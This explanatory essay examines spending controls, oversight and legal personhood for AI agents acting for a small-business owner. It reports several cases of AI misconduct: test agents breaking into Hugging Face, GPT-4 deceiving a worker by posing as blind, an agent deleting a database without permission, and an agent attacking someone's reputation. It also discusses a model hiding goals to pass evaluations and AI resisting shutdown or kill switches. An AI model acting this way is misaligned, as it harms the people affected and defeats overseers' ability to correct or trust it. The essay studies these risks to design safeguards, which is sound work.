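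A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI agents. Every order to an exchange goes through a broker, which can count them all. Maria's agents can spend through her card, her cloud account and any supplier who gives the firm credit, so no single company sees the total. Each supplier could refuse a suspicious number of orders, but if only one agent bought from each supplier, making six purchases an hour, it would look like an ordinary customer.

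### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI test, not from a customer's account. The incident is still useful because investigators later published how many agents took part and how long OpenAI took to find out, and both numbers are usually hard to get.

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counted about 700 agents. OpenAI called the figure accurate, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says the attack lasted from 8 to 13 July, while Fortune, using dates from Hugging Face, says it began on 9 July.

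Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the attack only on 20 July, eleven or twelve days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It made the discovery when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

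OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier.

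At $5,400 an hour, twelve days would cost Maria's firm about $1.56 million. She might notice wasted money sooner than OpenAI noticed a break-in, because suppliers send invoices. But OpenAI had monitoring software and people on call, which a six-person firm usually lacks. The alert in June also shows that response time includes more than detection, because after the tool worked, a person still had to judge whether what it had found was serious.

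### Four remedies

Suppose again that a wrong stock figure sends Maria's twenty agents shopping on supplier credit, and she takes three hours to react. Each of these remedies would reduce her loss:

| Remedy | Most she can lose | Cost on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,200 | None |
| One shared ledger with a $2,000 daily budget | $2,000 | Once the budget is gone, useful purchases stop as well |
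| A separate $100 daily budget for each agent | $1,800 | No agent can make a $150 purchase, even if the others have spent nothing |
| At most four agents working at once | $3,240 | The same work can take five times as long |
| A four-hour wait before any order goes out | Nothing, if she cancels the orders in time | Every delivery is later |

**A shared ledger.** The ledger is a program that keeps one running total for all the agents. It prevents the problem of the $500 balance by making each agent reserve money before it commits any:

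1. The agent asks to reserve $400.
2. The ledger adds up what the agents have already spent and reserved. If another $400 fits within the budget, it records the reservation. It does both in one step that no other request can interrupt.
3. If the purchase goes ahead, the agent confirms it. If not, the agent cancels, and the $400 becomes available again.

The first agent to ask gets its $400, and the ledger rejects the other nineteen requests before those agents sign anything. In Mohammadi's test, a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer that kept no permanent record. A real ledger would have to save every entry and might have to coordinate several computers. It also needs a rule for abandoned reservations, such as letting them expire after ten minutes. If the ledger breaks down, the firm either stops buying or buys without a limit.

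The ledger works only if the agents can't spend money without it, and an agent that knows the card number can type it into any checkout page. In Wang's design, a separate program holds the key that signs payments and first runs eight checks, including a limit per payment, a review of the first payment to anyone new, and the overall budget. The program keeps the budget figures and reservations where the agent can't change them. Wang acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds if an agent can reach the signing function directly. Maria would therefore have to take the card away from the agents and arrange for suppliers to accept only orders that come through the ledger, which some suppliers will not bother to do.

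Some harms are also hard to record in a ledger as dollar amounts, such as the harm from an email that sends the customer list to a stranger. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as lost money and exposed data, but somebody would still have to decide how much exposed data is acceptable in a day.

**Separate budgets.** If Maria divides the money in advance, the agents don't need to check a common total each time, and one faulty agent can't spend the others' share. In Mohammadi's simulation, when one group of agents misbehaved, giving each group its own limit raised the share of work an innocent group could complete from 48% to 89%. But money sits idle with agents that don't need it. Maria could instead combine a common total of $2,000 with a limit of $300 for each agent. The individual limits then add up to $6,000, which is safe only because the ledger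 also enforces the total.

An agent that starts sub-agents has to give them part of its own budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that subtracts whatever an agent hands over from its remaining budget, so that nobody can spend the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $500 could hand over minus $100 and end up with $600. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Software that enforces budgets needs testing against requests that no sensible person would make.

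**Capping how many agents run at once** reduces the first number in the exposure formula. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the limits on the site's own system for running agents. Only one agent job at a time can use a given AI engine, and by default a workflow can assign work to only one further agent. If each agent could start three more, the fifth round alone would add 243 agents. GitHub also imposes a 10-second wait between assignments, which nobody can switch off. The wait alone would still allow 360 assignments an hour, so the cap is the stronger control.

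GitHub also lets project owners limit how often each user can start a workflow, for example to five times an hour. Users with permission to change or manage the project are exempt unless the owner decides otherwise. The exemption is reasonable for people, but an agent using a manager's account presumably gets it too, along with the manager's other permissions.

The cap has to apply to the principal, not to each login or device, or Maria could accidentally exceed it by starting agents on two laptops. The service can count her agents only if it knows which requests come from agents and whom they act for, and recorded delegation would provide that information. A cap on the number of agents only slows the loss, since four agents would still spend $16,200 in fifteen hours, compared with three hours for twenty agents.

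**Delaying acts that are hard to reverse** gives a person time to cancel them. If orders are held for four hours and Maria reacts within three, she can cancel all of them. A review that would otherwise come too late then works as advance approval, if the person looks in time. An undo window, such as the one Railway's API once lacked, serves the same purpose for acts that the service can reverse afterwards.

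The delay has to be longer than people actually take to respond, including on nights and weekends, and many purchases can't wait that long because the seller may raise the price or run out. Maria could delay only large or unusual orders, but that would miss the useless purchases in this example, which cost $45 each. It would be better to delay orders once the day's total passed a certain amount, but that again requires the ledger.

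She also needs a quick way to cancel orders. After three hours, 360 are waiting. At a minute each, she would need six hours to go through them, but the first would go out after one hour. The system should therefore let her use a single command to stop the agents and cancel everything they have queued. OpenAI's staff could probably have stopped the test in June just as quickly, but they decided they didn't need to.

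## Does the lack of personhood still limit the agent?

Maria's AI agent can't own a laptop, owe a debt or hold a bank account. That may seem to guarantee that it can never have much influence. The argument has five premises:

1. To have large influence, an AI agent needs legal powers, such as owning property, making contracts and banking.
2. Only legal persons have these powers.
3. An AI agent is not a legal person.
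4. So it must act through a person who has them.
5. That person will limit what it does.

Therefore the lack of personhood limits an AI agent's influence.

### Who holds something like this view

Several writers accept parts of the argument. At Davos in 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said countries must decide now whether to recognise AI systems as persons who can hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. The decision is urgent only if a lot depends on those rights, so Harari seems to accept something close to the first premise. But The Christian Post reports that he also said AIs had acted as functional persons for the past decade, for example on social media. They did so without any country first granting them rights.

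Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept the middle steps of the argument. They write that under current law, AI systems have no rights or duties and belong to the companies that create them, whose leaders make nearly all the decisions about the systems. They also think humans can reliably control today's systems, since a company can switch off a model that misbehaves. But they expect the lack of rights to make more capable systems more dangerous.

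Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, wants the law to keep treating AI systems as tools and property for now because he worries that companies would blame artificial persons for harm the companies had caused. His reason is not that this treatment restrains AI systems. He points out that software already makes trades for people without being a person.

### Influence without legal powers

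An agent can exert some kinds of influence through practical power alone, without owning anything or making a contract. One agent deleted PocketOS's database although it had no right to do so, and another, MJ Rathbun, attacked Scott Shambaugh's reputation with a blog post.

Software can even control money in this way. *Toward Web 4.0*, a paper on AI agents and blockchains, considers agents that vote, submit proposals and hold assets in decentralised autonomous organisations. These groups manage shared money through votes recorded on a blockchain. An agent might vote for a faulty update to the program that holds the money, and the members could lose their savings. According to the paper, no current framework assigns liability for this. A rule against AI voters would be hard to enforce because no current standard reliably distinguishes them from human voters.

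However, practical power is not enough for much ordinary business. A packaging supplier would be unwise to give a year's credit to an anonymous digital wallet, because it would have nobody to sue if the payments stopped. The supplier could ask for payment before each delivery, but a landlord or bank might refuse to deal with the wallet at all. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but reasonable for activities that depend on credit, land or the courts.

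### Legal powers without personhood

AI agents are not legal persons, despite some publicity to the contrary. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave a chatbot online "residency", which Chesterman calls publicity stunts. In the same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, but that none has to.

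An AI agent cannot hold rights under a contract, but it can do the act that creates them for someone else. When Maria's agent signed the $48,000 packaging contract, her firm acquired a debt and a right to twelve deliveries. So the claim that only legal persons have legal powers needs qualifying.

Under Roman law, a slave was not a legal person, but an owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for the slave to trade with. Leibo and colleagues explain that the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Chesterman doubts that the law of slavery is a good model for anything today. Still, it shows that a legal system can let a non-person do business.

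### Two meanings of "through a person"

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the fourth premise. An agent acts through Maria in a legal sense when the law treats its act as hers, and in a practical sense when she decides whether the act happens. When the agent signed the packaging contract at 2:10 a.m., it acted through Maria only in the legal sense, because she was asleep and did not decide whether to sign.

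For its acts to have legal effect, an agent only needs to act through a person in the legal sense. But Maria can limit the agent only if it acts through her in the practical sense. The argument doesn't show that an agent that acts through her in the legal sense also does so in the practical sense.

Maria's credentials let the agent do most of what its lack of personhood would otherwise prevent. It still can't own what it buys, appear before a notary or bring a lawsuit in its own name, but it could run most of a small business without doing any of these things.

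An agent that uses a stranger's password or the private key to an ownerless wallet might not be acting through a person, even in the legal sense.

### Will the person limit the agent?

The fifth premise is a prediction about people, and earlier evidence gives several reasons to doubt it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Maria can't properly read 300 requests an hour. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded before humans can intervene.

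The person may not know that the agent exists. Blycha and colleagues believe that AI agents are now used without approval in most organisations and that directors are frequently unaware of them, but they give no figures. If they are right, many companies are principals of agents that nobody in charge decided to use.

An agent may also persuade a person to help it. Salib and Goldstein recount a safety test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was told to hire a human online to solve a puzzle designed to keep computers out. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person, and the worker gave it the solution. The test is limited evidence because the researchers set the task, but it shows how software can get past a requirement that a human be involved.

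People sometimes limit their agents. Summer Yue ran to her computer to stop one, and participants in Yan's experiment refused more than half of the overreaching actions that needed their approval. So the premise should say that the person *may* limit the agent. This makes the conclusion much weaker, because the limit depends on what the person does.

### What a defender can reply

Maria may revoke the agent's access at any time, which is a major difference between an agent that borrows her powers and one that has its own. But revocation only works if she wants to use it and can find every credential, including tokens the agent has obtained elsewhere. It also doesn't undo a contract that already binds the firm. Chesterman thinks a "kill switch" is reassuring only while machines remain fallible, since a much more capable system might predict or prevent its use. That concern is about future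 systems, whereas Maria's immediate problem is that she may not know she needs to revoke the agent's access.

Another reply is that the agent can never get rich, because whatever it gains belongs to someone else. If it earns $100,000 for Maria's firm, the firm owns the money and its creditors can seize it. An agent that owned the money could lawfully refuse to hand it over. This is perhaps the best argument against giving AI personhood, but control of money can matter as much as ownership. A pension fund manager owns none of the fund's investments but can still influence many companies. The agent may also gain things nobody can easily seize, such as copied information or the trust of Maria's customers.

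The agent also has no standing to sue if a bank freezes the account it uses or Maria deletes the agent. It could write to the bank in Maria's name, and the bank might believe the letter, but the agent would still lose once she disagreed. This makes the agent easier to stop than a person with rights, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it may also make the agent harder to deter, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose from another penalty.

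Checks that require Maria in person can also recur. The agent can't pass one alone, but if it tells her that the bank requires her fingerprint, she may provide it without asking why.

Finally, someone harmed by an agent has a named person to pursue. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A large company with a known address is a good defendant, but many principals are not. Leibo and colleagues add that an owner may deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so the prospect of one can restrain an agent beforehand only by giving the principal a reason to watch it.

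These replies show that other people have more ways to stop an agent if it is not a legal person, but those people might not use them.

### Four versions of Maria

In the following thought experiments, Maria tells the agent to increase sales but behaves differently each time. A useful question in each case is what would change if the agent became a legal person.

**Maria approves everything.** No act takes effect until she has read and understood it. The agent proposes a $12,000 advertising contract, and she refuses. The agent has no money of its own, so it can't hire the advertising agency itself. If it were a legal person with savings, it could sign the contract for itself, and her refusal would protect only her firm. The argument succeeds here because Maria decides which legal powers the agent may use and it has none of its own. But she has to read every request, which removes much of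 the benefit of having an agent.

The agent's lack of personhood makes almost no difference while Maria sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. During the night, the agent signs the advertising contract, offers every customer a 20% discount and spends $5,000 on the firm's card. When Maria wakes up, she cancels its credentials. That prevents further acts, but the firm may still owe $12,000 and have to honour the discounts that customers have accepted. A human employee with the same authority is a legal person, but could have bound the firm in the same way. The card's limit would have stopped either of them from spending beyond it.

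**The card still works after its owner dies.** If Maria died, the other people at her firm would probably notice what the agent was doing. But suppose she also owned a small web shop that only she and the agent ran. The shop earns $2,000 a month after paying for stock, and the agent spends $1,500 of that on advertising and servers with her personal card. The bank pays the card bill automatically from an account that held $9,000 when she died. If nothing else changes, the account grows by $500 a month and holds $16,000 when the card expires fourteen months after her death.

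The shop and the money belong to Maria's estate, so her heirs can take both without asking the agent. If the agent were a legal person and owned the shop, they might have no claim to it. The lack of personhood limits the agent a great deal once somebody finds the account, but until then the agent can carry on much as before.

Leibo and colleagues add that people might come to trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep using it after its owner died. The agent could work well for a long time, then fail because it or the world around it had changed.

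**Maria does whatever the agent advises.** After two years of good advice, she no longer questions it. Suppose she takes back all its credentials, but it still advises her to borrow $200,000 against her house to expand the firm. She fills in the application, scans her fingerprint and signs the deed before a notary. Every check works as designed, because Maria is there and consents.

The agent has no credentials or legal personality, but it can influence the user to make a transaction that it could not have completed with her passwords alone. Making the agent a legal person would add little to this influence. Human advisers can influence trusting clients in the same way, but lawyers and financial advisers usually need a licence and owe their clients duties. A court can also undo some transactions when an adviser has abused a client's trust. It is less clear how these protections would apply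 to software.

Governments could defer to agents in the same way. Leibo and colleagues note that people may see AI systems as more competent and less biased than humans, and that Albania's government claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement. If a human official has to sign the resulting contracts, the agent's power depends on how often that official disagrees with it.

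### Which constraints survive

The table compares the constraints under the four grades of oversight. It assumes that Maria makes up her own mind whenever she looks.

| Constraint | Approval | Review | Alarm | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria can refuse an act in advance | Survives | Lost | Survives only for acts held for her | Lost |
| Maria can cancel the credentials | Survives | Survives, but after the act | Survives once an alarm reaches her | Lost, unless someone else can cancel them |
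| The bank or card issuer enforces a spending cap | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives until someone raises the cap |
| The agent's gains belong to someone else | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives in law, but the owner has to find them |
| The agent can't go to court for itself | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, but helps only if someone acts against it |
| Some acts require Maria in person | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, so those acts stop |
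| A victim can pursue a named person | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weak if nobody can identify or collect from that person |

The spending cap and the in-person checks are the most reliable constraints while Maria is away, because other people or companies enforce them. The issuer could impose the same cap on a person, so the cap does not depend on the agent's legal status. The rules about property and courts do depend on that status, but they limit the agent only if somebody invokes them.

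If Maria follows all the agent's advice, the approval column is too favourable. She could refuse each act but never does, and she attends every check that requires her.

### Keep AI without personhood

If the original argument is right, the obvious policy is to deny AI agents legal personality and make sure that their principals supervise them. Chesterman supports the same policy because he thinks personhood would weaken accountability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which might own nothing. He rejects the comparison with companies because people can usually trace a company's decisions to human managers and shareholders.

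Chesterman would instead make software traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm. He describes several options for future legislation, including "functional recognition", which would let an agent act for humans in limited fields but never in its own name. A person would remain responsible. Much of this resembles current contract law, but the oversight and financial security would help people harmed by an agent.

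The main objection is that a ban on personhood does not by itself restrain an agent with working credentials. The ban preserves the heirs' right to Maria's web shop but does not help them find it. It is better at preventing companies from creating an AI that can be sued in their place than at stopping an agent that nobody monitors.

### Give agents a limited legal status

Leibo and colleagues think the law could give an agent only the rights and responsibilities that solve a particular problem. One such combination, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage", would let a court penalise an agent that has no vote. They think the law could do this without first settling whether the agent is conscious. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious.

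They consider a simpler alternative, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. The sponsor could be an owner, who may sell or destroy the agent, or a guardian, who must look after its affairs. Neither arrangement works for an agent whose sponsor is dead or untraceable, so they would give such an agent its own legal status.

An agent might have to register and put money into an escrow fund, a modern version of the *peculium*. A court could pay victims from the fund and cancel the registration. Model providers and other agents would then refuse to deal with it. A penalty might deter other agents, or cause a faulty one to be shut down or corrected.

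The fund addresses Chesterman's worry about a defendant with no money, but only up to the amount it holds. If the agent has $10,000 and causes $60,000 of harm, courts or lawmakers still have to decide who owes the other $50,000. Capping the owner's liability at the fund, as Roman law did, would leave the victim with that loss. The law could also require Maria to buy insurance or deposit money without giving her agent any legal status, so that status is most useful when there is no owner on whom to impose these requirements.

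A sanctioned agent might also escape its penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas a human can't easily take on a new identity. Leibo and colleagues suggest non-transferable identities, deposits that an agent forfeits for misconduct, and records of which agent created which. They also consider whether the agents and organisations that supervised the wrongdoer should share responsibility. Such rules might prevent evasion, but they could punish agents and organisations that had done nothing wrong. They could also fail if poor people sold their credentials to agents on a black market.

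### Give AI systems rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose broader rights for a different reason. They are concerned with future systems that have different goals from ours, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough to threaten humans but not certain to win a conflict. Under current law, a company has good reason to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system has reason to resist because either would prevent it from achieving its goals.

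They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first in each cell and the AI systems' second.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

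If the AI systems keep the peace, the humans get 5 by attacking and only 3 by keeping it. If the AI systems attack, the humans get 1 by attacking back and 0 otherwise. The AI systems face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. Humans might then supply computing power in return for a cure for cancer. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a serious breach. Over time, the gains from trade could be enormous, and a war would end them.

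Suppose trade adds 10 to each side's payoff if both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 13 to each side, more than the 5 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace a stable outcome but not the only one, and peace holds only if each side expects the other to keep it.

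Salib and Goldstein think other kinds of rights would help less. A right not to be switched off mostly benefits one side at the other's expense, and humans can't credibly promise to respect it for ever. Trade can benefit both sides, and they think it could continue even if AI became better than humans at every task, because AI systems might still gain by leaving some work to humans and concentrating on what they did best.

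Property rights could also increase the danger. A system might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer had any need to trade or any reason to fear humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a system may need nothing from us, and that their proposed rights would not remove every risk of conflict. They also did not design the proposal for systems like Maria's agent, since they regard today's systems as too weak for such a conflict.

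*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives a smaller reason to let AI systems own property. It cites a proposal by Greenblatt and Fish that money might help humans bargain with AI systems about safety. The offer works only if someone can pay the system what they promised. A company could try to keep such a promise by holding money for the system, but the system could not sue if the company changed its mind.

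*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to combine rights with human control. It suggests that systems that cannot be aligned with human values would probably not qualify for natural personhood, so the law would not prevent humans from installing off-switches in them. This would require identifying those systems correctly, but a capable system would have a reason to appear well behaved during the test.

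### Require registration

The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would not require giving agents personhood, because a registered agent remains a legal object. It would mainly help a victim who knows that an agent caused the harm but not whose agent it was.

They argue that a registry would also make strict liability more practical. A company that has to pay for any harm its agents cause needs to know which agents it has and how to insure them. Otherwise, they fear, the scale of the risk could discourage companies from using agents at all.

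Some companies may not register their agents, especially if nobody in charge knows about them. A registry would have helped Maria's heirs find the agent that ran her web shop, but only if she had registered it and they had known to look. Even then, the agent could have kept trading until they acted.

### Build agents that obey the law

Maria can't restrain the agent if she is asleep or dead, and she might not if she trusts it too much, so another approach is to build some of the restraint into the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. The article is one of 21 peer-reviewed works that Raji and Bashir (2026) selected for their review of the field, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. In principle, a law-following agent would refuse to enter a rival's server even if Maria told it to, and would still refuse after her death.

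The agent would have to know what the law requires, which even judges may find difficult. In the Perplexity case, a district court and an appeals court disagreed about whether the same software probably broke an anti-hacking law. An agent that refused whenever the law was uncertain would turn down much useful work, while one that chose the most convenient reading might offer little protection. Agents that work across borders would also face conflicting laws.

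Obeying the law would not prevent every costly mistake. Maria's twenty agents could lawfully spend $16,200 on stock that nobody needed, and an adviser could lawfully recommend a bad loan. Developers also need to know whether the training has worked. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with unwanted goals, which it planned to hide until it had passed its evaluations. An agent might similarly obey the law during testing and break it later, so it would still need outside limits on what its credentials can do.
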